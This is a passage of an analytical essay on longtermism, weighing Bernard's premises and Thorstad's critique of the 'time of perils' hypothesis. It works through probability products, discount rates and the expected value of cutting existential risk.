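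Bernard doubts that anyone knows how good a human life must be to be worth living, or that the long improvement in health and wealth will continue. Falling birth rates could also keep the population small. Animals might matter more than people if settlers take farms and wildlife with them. AI could make cultivated meat widely available, but many people want food they regard as natural. Ecosystems may be too complex for even advanced AI to improve reliably.

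Only the largest estimates of future value require digital minds, which could turn energy into well-being more efficiently than human bodies do. Bernard worries that AI trained on human data can imitate the signs of consciousness, so we may not know which systems are conscious. If some are conscious and have no rights, there will be economic pressure to exploit them.

The premise about aliens is stronger than it needs to be, since friendly aliens might help. But if humanity died out, aliens with similar values might settle the same space, and Bernard agreed with a commenter that extinction would then matter less. He admitted he was uncomfortable letting his priorities depend on something so hard to know.

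William MacAskill's *Better Futures* essays, published by the research organization Forethought in 2025, raise a different problem. In one illustration, humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and if it survives, it can expect a future only 10% as good as the best possible one. Guaranteeing survival would then add 2% of the best future's value, while making the surviving future as good as possible would add 72%, 36 times as much. On these numbers, preventing extinction could still be worth far more than global health work, but work to improve the future that survivors get would be a serious alternative.

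### Which lives count, and how much

The last two premises are moral. An additive view (17) holds that the value of a future is the sum of the value in it, so enough good lives add up to an overwhelming total. The best-known version, totalism, adds up everyone's well-being, whenever they live. If average well-being matters instead, a trillion extra people with ordinary lives might add no value. Bernard doubts this premise because population ethics, the study of how to compare populations of different sizes, is full of conflicting intuitions and impossibility theorems.

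A commenter on Bernard's post pointed out that several rivals of totalism can support the same conclusion. Critical-level views count a life as a gain only if its well-being exceeds a set level, but they still add up the results, so they are additive by Bernard's definition. Some person-affecting views give no weight to creating new people, but even these could imply that survival is enormously valuable if better medicine let people alive today live for an extremely long time. They could also support building AI faster, because people would die while waiting for the medicine.

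The other moral premise (18) is that future lives lose little value merely because they are in the future. The form of the discount matters more than its size. If every future life counts for 1% of a present one, the future's value falls by a factor of 100 and may still be vast. But at a discount rate of 1% a year, an endless future in which every year is as good as this one is worth only about 100 years of the present. Many economists discount the future, partly because it is uncertain. But the models in the previous section already include the chance of extinction, so discounting for that risk would count it twice.

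### Multiplying the premises

In a footnote, Bernard calculates the probability of the whole argument, assuming that all 18 premises are necessary, independent and equally likely. The chance that all are true is 0.00038% if each has a probability of 50%, and 0.56% if each has a probability of 75%. At 25% each, it is 0.0000000015%, though Bernard gives a figure 100 times as high.

Bernard warns that this calculation is subject to the multiple-stage fallacy, in which someone splits a claim into many stages, gives each a middling probability, and ends up with a tiny product. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who named the fallacy, gave the example of the forecaster Nate Silver, who in 2015 divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave him about even odds at each, and arrived at 2%. Trump won. The probability of each stage should assume that all the earlier ones have gone well.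 This can push it close to 100%, and people are often reluctant to go that high. They may also overlook routes that skip a stage.

Bernard's example of such a link is that AI that can solve the other existential risks is also more likely to be able to stop misaligned AI. This correlation makes the true probability higher than the product of the individual probabilities. But some premises make others less likely. If alignment is very hard, as premise 3 requires, then keeping AI aligned indefinitely is probably harder too, and treating the two as independent makes the argument look more likely to hold than it is.

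A bigger problem is that the first five premises don't belong in the product. Taken literally, they describe a catastrophe that happens, and if AI permanently disempowers all of humanity, the good future in the later premises never arrives. The TOP case requires only a substantial chance of that catastrophe. Multiplying the probabilities of these steps gives an estimate of that chance. Carlsmith used his probabilities this way and put the risk at about 5% by 2070, and later at more than 10%. A 10% risk of catastrophe supports the claim that existential risk is high, so it shouldn't reduce the probability of the TOP case by 90%.

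Without those five, 13 premises remain. The table compares them with the full list and with the four main claims, again assuming independence.

| Probability of each part | 4 main claims | 13 premises | 18 premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.25% | 0.012% | 0.00038% |
| 75% | 32% | 2.4% | 0.56% |
| 90% | 66% | 25% | 15% |

The answer depends a lot on how we divide the argument. The whole argument reaches 1% if each of the 18 premises has a probability of about 77%, or if each of the four claims has a probability of about 32%. Using fewer parts isn't necessarily more accurate, because a broad claim can depend on premises that are easy to overlook. Someone who gives 50% to the claim that aligned AI will bring the risk down for good, and who thinks all five of its premises are necessary, must give those premises an average of about 87%, each conditional on the ones before. Few people who had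 read Bernard's doubts about those premises would be that confident.

Even if the probabilities are right, their product doesn't account for what happens when a premise fails. The future would be smaller if people never settle space, but it could be worse than extinction if animals or digital minds suffer on a vast scale. A 6% chance of a vast good future combined with a 5% chance of an equally vast bad one has the same expected value as a 1% chance of the good one alone. If the bad future were more likely than the good one, preventing extinction would do enormous harm in expectation.

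## Will risk fall, and how probable must that be? Thorstad and his critics

Bernard's premises cover only one way existential risk might fall. *High risk, low reward* examines three others: growing wisdom, economic growth and space settlement. Pessimists believe the risk is high because people have invented technologies with unprecedented destructive power. Thorstad points out that future technologies will probably be far more powerful, so the same reasoning suggests the risk will rise. Anyone who expects it to fall from 20% per century to 0.01% has to explain what will cause this 2,000-fold drop.

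### Wisdom, wealth and space

Sagan thought humanity was in danger because its power had outgrown its wisdom. Ord treats humanity as a single young agent that could acquire virtues such as patience and unity even if individual people don't. Thorstad complains that neither explains why humanity would mature in this way or how much that would reduce the risk.

He tries to work it out for unity. A united humanity would care about everyone's safety, but a country with 5% of the world's people already has 5% of the reason to care. Uniting the world would therefore make the risk at most 20 times as important to whoever governs it. (Thorstad writes that many countries are this large. Only India and China are, though for the United States the factor would still be only about 24.)

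This calculation is weaker than it looks, because risk need not fall in proportion to how much governments care. If two countries are racing to build a dangerous weapon only because each fears the other, uniting them could remove nearly all the risk the race creates. But Thorstad's main complaint still holds, because the possibility of unity is no reason to expect it within a century or two.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's argument from economic growth is much more detailed. In his 2020 model, society divides its workers between producing consumer goods and producing safety, and existential risk at time t is

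δ_t = δ × C_t^ε × H_t^(−β)

where C_t is the output of consumer goods, H_t is the output of safety, and δ, ε and β are constants. As people get richer, extra consumption improves their lives less, and they have more to lose by dying. It therefore makes sense to move workers and researchers into safety. Aschenbrenner proves that if the benefit of extra consumption falls fast enough, and consumption doesn't raise the risk much faster than safety lowers it, the best allocation of resources drives the risk exponentially towards zero. The risk may rise for several centuries first.

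Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for a time of perils, but he doubts that consumption is what makes the world dangerous. Pessimists mostly fear technology, and a society that closed its biotechnology industry would still know how to make pathogens. Safety research can be dangerous too, since a system that deflects asteroids from Earth could also send them towards it. Aschenbrenner's result also assumes that society allocates resources optimally, but each country would prefer others to pay for the world's safety.

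The asteroid example doesn't apply to every safety measure. *Envisioning a world immune to global catastrophic biological risks* (Shulman, 2020) describes cheap tests for any pathogen and physical barriers modelled on those of the most secure laboratories. Both would be hard to turn into weapons. Growth can also help without producing optimal spending, since even selfish people want more protection as they get richer. The length of the perilous period is a bigger problem. If it lasts ten centuries instead of two, the value of a 10% cut in this century's risk falls from 160v to 27v, even with a post-peril risk of 0.01%.

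Space settlement would protect people against asteroids and supervolcanoes, since these disasters rarely strike two planets at once. But natural risks are a tiny part of Ord's one-in-six estimate of total risk, and he puts climate change at only one in 1,000, so removing both would hardly change the total. Thorstad doubts that "a few stubborn Martian colonists" would defeat a superintelligent machine in control of the Earth. The distances between stars could give people years of warning, but he expects interstellar settlement to take many millennia.

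A colony on Mars might do better against a pandemic than Thorstad suggests. Travellers infected before a journey of several months would often fall ill before they arrived. But a determined attacker could get around this, and the colony would have to survive without supplies from Earth. Advanced AI could also allow humans to settle other stars much sooner, but then the argument depends on AI again.

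Thorstad set aside the argument from AI, which Bernard took up. Thorstad later criticized the singularity hypothesis, the idea that AI will rapidly improve itself until it far exceeds human intelligence. The book *More Everything Forever* also draws on him to dispute the hope that aligned AI will solve humanity's problems. Doubts about the speed of progress don't settle whether it will, because an aligned AI could make people safe even if it took a century to develop, and might not even if it arrived next year.

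### Shulman's case for a lasting fall

Shulman thinks humanity is more likely than not to reach a robust state in which the risk is close to zero. He relies on aligned AI, local production and defences against disease, and he also expects wealth and technology to protect people from natural disasters and neutral countries from nuclear winter. His most general reason is that advanced technology makes stable policies possible. For instance, AI police could enforce a treaty against wars with weapons of mass destruction for billions of years. The world would move from one arrangement to another until it found a stable one.

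This last argument has a gap, because extinction is also permanent. Suppose every century carries a 20% risk of extinction, and the survivors then have some chance of entering a lasting safe state. That chance must be 25% per century for humanity to have even odds of reaching safety before going extinct. If it is 1%, humanity has about a 4% chance of ever reaching safety.

But 4% may be enough. If the risk in the safe state is 0.01% per century, a 10% cut in this century's risk is still worth nearly 10v, about 100 times its value in a world where safety is impossible. Shulman similarly says that a 50% chance of safety gives civilization almost the same life expectancy "on a log scale" as certainty, since halving a million centuries still leaves half a million. His critics therefore need to be extremely confident that a safe state is unattainable, unless they think it would probably be bad.

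### Survival as evidence of safety

We also have reason to expect lower risk later because survival is evidence of safety. Suppose we give even odds to two possibilities, that the risk is 20% in every century or that it is 0.1% in every century. The expected risk is then about 10% per century. Humanity has an 11% chance of lasting ten centuries in the dangerous world and a 99% chance in the safe one. If it lasts that long, we should be about 90% confident that we live in the safe world, and the expected risk falls to 2%, even though the actual risk has not changed in either world.

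*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, uses similar uncertainty to argue for a long future. The Stern Review, a British report on the economics of climate change, assumed an extinction risk of 0.1% a year, which gives humanity less than one chance in 22,000 of lasting 10,000 years. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks this rate is at least ten times too high. If we give even odds to Stern's rate and a rate ten times lower, the chance of lasting 10,000 years is about 18%, almost all of it from the lower rate. Over long periods, the lowest plausible rate dominates the average, an effect for which Shulman cites a paper by the economist Martin Weitzman.

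A longer expected future doesn't by itself make reducing the risk more valuable. In the Simple Model, a 10% cut is worth 0.1v at any constant risk, so it is worth 0.1v here whatever odds we give the two worlds.

The value of the cut has to be calculated separately for each world before averaging. At even odds, a 10% cut lowers the expected risk by about one percentage point, and surviving the century is worth about 500v on average. Multiplying these averages gives 5v, which is 50 times too high, because the cut adds almost nothing to the chance of survival in the safe world, the only one with a long future. It adds a lot only in the dangerous world, where the future is short.

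Getting more than this requires the risk to fall within a single world, so that the people the cut saves go on to enjoy the long future. *Extinction risk and longtermism* gives a reason why it might, using a distinction from Owen Cotton-Barratt. The risk of nuclear war lasts as long as the weapons exist, whereas the risk from developing superintelligent AI may come from a transition and end once humanity has made it through. This is a good reason to expect one large risk to fall, but the others would remain unless AI dealt with them too.

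### Whether a small chance is enough

Thorstad called the time of perils hypothesis "probably false" in the abstract of his 2022 paper, and found the arguments for it inconclusive in the later version. Chappell replies in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* (2025) that neither verdict makes the expected value low. Someone who is 99% confident in a model with low stakes still has to count the other 1%, and if the stakes there are extremely high, they will dominate the average. To rule out high stakes, Chappell argues, a critic must show that the most favourable scenario is "not just unlikely, but vanishingly so". He makes an exception for cases where an equally bad possibility cancels out the good one.

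Both sides accept the arithmetic. Thorstad had already agreed in 2022 that a one-in-a-million chance of a strong version of the hypothesis would often be enough. In December 2025, he replied to Chappell that strong claims need evidence before anyone gives them even a small probability like 1%. He calls assigning such a probability without that evidence the "nontrivial probability gambit".

The strong version claims that risk is 10–20% this century, that it will drop by a factor of 10,000 or more within a few centuries, and that it will then stay low without exception for perhaps a million years. Thorstad doesn't find it obvious that the probability that all three claims are true is near 1%, or even near one in 100,000. Anyone can invent scenarios with enormous stakes, such as a dictator named Carol who tortures everyone for a very long time. Most detailed claims about the far future must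 have tiny probabilities, because they can't all be true together.

Chappell responded that his 1% was an illustration, and that he had not set out to persuade people who consider the hypothesis's probability negligible. Others offer such numbers as their own estimates. *Extinction risk and longtermism* gives a probability of 5–10% that something will secure humanity's long-term survival. When a commenter asked why the figure was not 0.5% or 50%, its author called it a subjective judgement.

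Thorstad is right to ask for more than that, but Carol is a poor comparison. Most people want humanity to survive and some work toward it, while nobody is working to put Carol in power. Anyone who thinks the risk has risen from one in 10,000 to one in six has already accepted a more than 1,000-fold change. The claim that the risk will now stay high for as long as humanity lasts is also a claim about the future, and it needs evidence too.

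The hardest part to believe is that the risk stays low "without exception". Suppose the risk falls to 0.01% after two centuries, but one century in a hundred is as dangerous as this one. The value of a 10% cut then drops from 160v to about 8v. New technologies could easily cause such relapses, so even a high probability that the risk will fall soon doesn't justify the same confidence in the strong version.

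In a comment on Chappell's post, tobycrisford raised a related objection that assigning a 10% probability to lasting safety commits you to believing that the risk in some distant century may be almost zero, which sounds as overconfident as dismissing the hypothesis. The commenter later withdrew the objection because the risk can fall slowly. If it falls only in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of centuries, the expected value of the future is still infinite.

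That concession went too far, because the sum grows extremely slowly. Suppose the risk is one in six this century, one in seven the next, one in eight the century after, and so on. If every century has the same value, the next billion years are worth only about 72v in expectation, and a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth 1.4v. If the value of a century grows linearly, the same cut is worth about a million v. A gradual decline in risk can therefore make the stakes astronomical, but only if the value of a century also grows.

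### Finding the threshold

How probable a time of perils must be depends on how valuable it would make a cut in risk. In the two-century time of perils, a 10% cut is worth 160v, compared with an assumed 0.1v if the risk never falls. With 1% credence in the time of perils, the expected value of the cut is about 1.7v. The two possibilities contribute equally to the expected value at a credence of about one in 1,600. Assigning 50% to each of Bernard's 18 premises and multiplying gives a credence of 0.00038%, at which the time of perils adds only 0.0006v.

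The next table repeats the calculation under other assumptions. The third column gives the credence at which a time of perils contributes as much as a world where the risk stays at 20%. With linear growth, the cut is worth 0.5v in that world instead of 0.1v.

| Post-peril risk and growth | Value of a 10% cut in a time of perils | Credence for equal contributions | Contribution at 0.00038% |
|---|---|---|---|
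| 0.1%, constant value | 16v | 1 in 160 | 0.00006v |
| 0.01%, constant value | 160v | 1 in 1,600 | 0.0006v |
| One in a million, constant value | 16,000v | 1 in 160,000 | 0.06v |
| 0.01%, linear growth | 1.6 million v | 1 in 3.2 million | 6v |

In the last row, even a probability of 0.00038% is enough for the time of perils to dominate. But if value grew linearly throughout this future, a century would eventually be worth thousands of times as much as the present one, so that assumption needs its own evidence. Thorstad cites the demographic projections and also points out that a spacefaring civilization might not want to expand in every direction for centuries.

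At the one-in-1,600 threshold, where the contributions are equal, the time of perils only doubles the value of the cut, which doesn't make it overwhelmingly important. A 1% credence makes the cut 17 times as valuable as it would be without any fall in risk, or less than three times as valuable if post-peril risk is 0.1%. So 1% credence doesn't establish astronomical stakes unless the stakes in the favourable scenario are far higher than in these examples.

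Thorstad doesn't expect a single objection to remove all the value. In Into AI Safety's *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, he describes a planned book, *Beyond Longtermism*, which will combine many challenges that might together be enough. As an illustration, the 1.6 million v in the table falls to 16v if the time of perils has a probability of 1%, the growth in value has a probability of 1% given the time of perils, and there is a 10% chance that the right moral theory counts future lives fully. That is still a lot, but a few more doubts of the same size would bring it below 0.1v.

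### Fanaticism and risk aversion

A 1% credence isn't tiny, but the chance that a particular project makes the difference is much smaller. In the two-century peril, a project that removes 0.01% of this century's risk raises the chance of reaching safety by 1.6 in 100,000. Multiplying that by a 1% credence in the hypothesis gives a chance of about one in six million. With a credence of 0.00038%, the chance is about one in 16 billion.

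Whether acting on such chances is fanatical depends on which probabilities are small enough to ignore. The mathematician Émile Borel recommended ignoring probabilities of around one in a million, which would rule out both. The philosopher Bradley Monton's cut-off is about one in two quadrillion, which would allow both. It also matters whether we judge each project separately or all of them together, because a thousand such projects could have a much larger chance of success than any one alone.

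Someone who doesn't ignore small probabilities may still be risk-averse, preferring a smaller but more reliable benefit. One simple model of this squares the probability of getting the better of two results. Suppose a 10% cut in risk is worth 160v with a probability of 1% and 0.1v otherwise. Its expected value is about 1.7v, but this rule values the cut at less than 0.12v.

That calculation assumes risk aversion about the difference one makes. A person can instead be risk-averse about how the whole world turns out, and so give extra weight to the worst outcomes. If extinction is the worst outcome, preventing it becomes more important. But if a long future full of suffering would be worse, preventing extinction could become less attractive, because it keeps that future possible.

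### If the TOP case fails

Even if the risk never falls, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth 0.1v, or ten years of value for the whole world. Thorstad acknowledges that the benefits to people alive today may be enough to justify paying for some work on existential risk, and that his arguments do little to challenge such work.

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, Shulman and Thornley develop this case for governments. They discuss a prominent argument from longtermism, roughly the view that effects on the far future matter most. They think democratic governments can't use this argument to guide their policy, because it implies that humanity should reduce existential risk even if the present generation must make extreme sacrifices. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis doesn't have this problem.

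In such an analysis, governments put a price on small reductions in people's risk of death. If the United States pays $10 million for each life it expects to save, cutting every American's risk of dying in a catastrophe by one in 10,000 is worth about $340 billion.

A donor whose alternative is giving to global health faces a much stricter test. The same cut for all eight billion people alive would save 800,000 lives in expectation, or 32 million years of life if each person has 40 years left. At roughly $100 per year of life, the best global health charities could do as much good for $3.2 billion. A project that achieved the cut for $100 billion would easily be worth it for the United States government, but it would do only about one-thirtieth as much good per dollar as those charities. To be ten times as cost-effective as global health, about the most that the CURVE report on the next few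 generations found likely, the project would have to cost no more than $320 million.

This case needs no assumptions about the risk centuries from now, but it still requires the risk to be high today and somebody to know how to reduce it. It also changes which disasters deserve attention. If the far future doesn't count, killing everyone is only about ten times as bad as killing a tenth of humanity. The forecasters Bernard cites considered a global catastrophe from AI at least ten times as likely as extinction. If such a catastrophe would kill a tenth of humanity, preventing catastrophes that humanity would survive could matter at least as much as preventing extinction.
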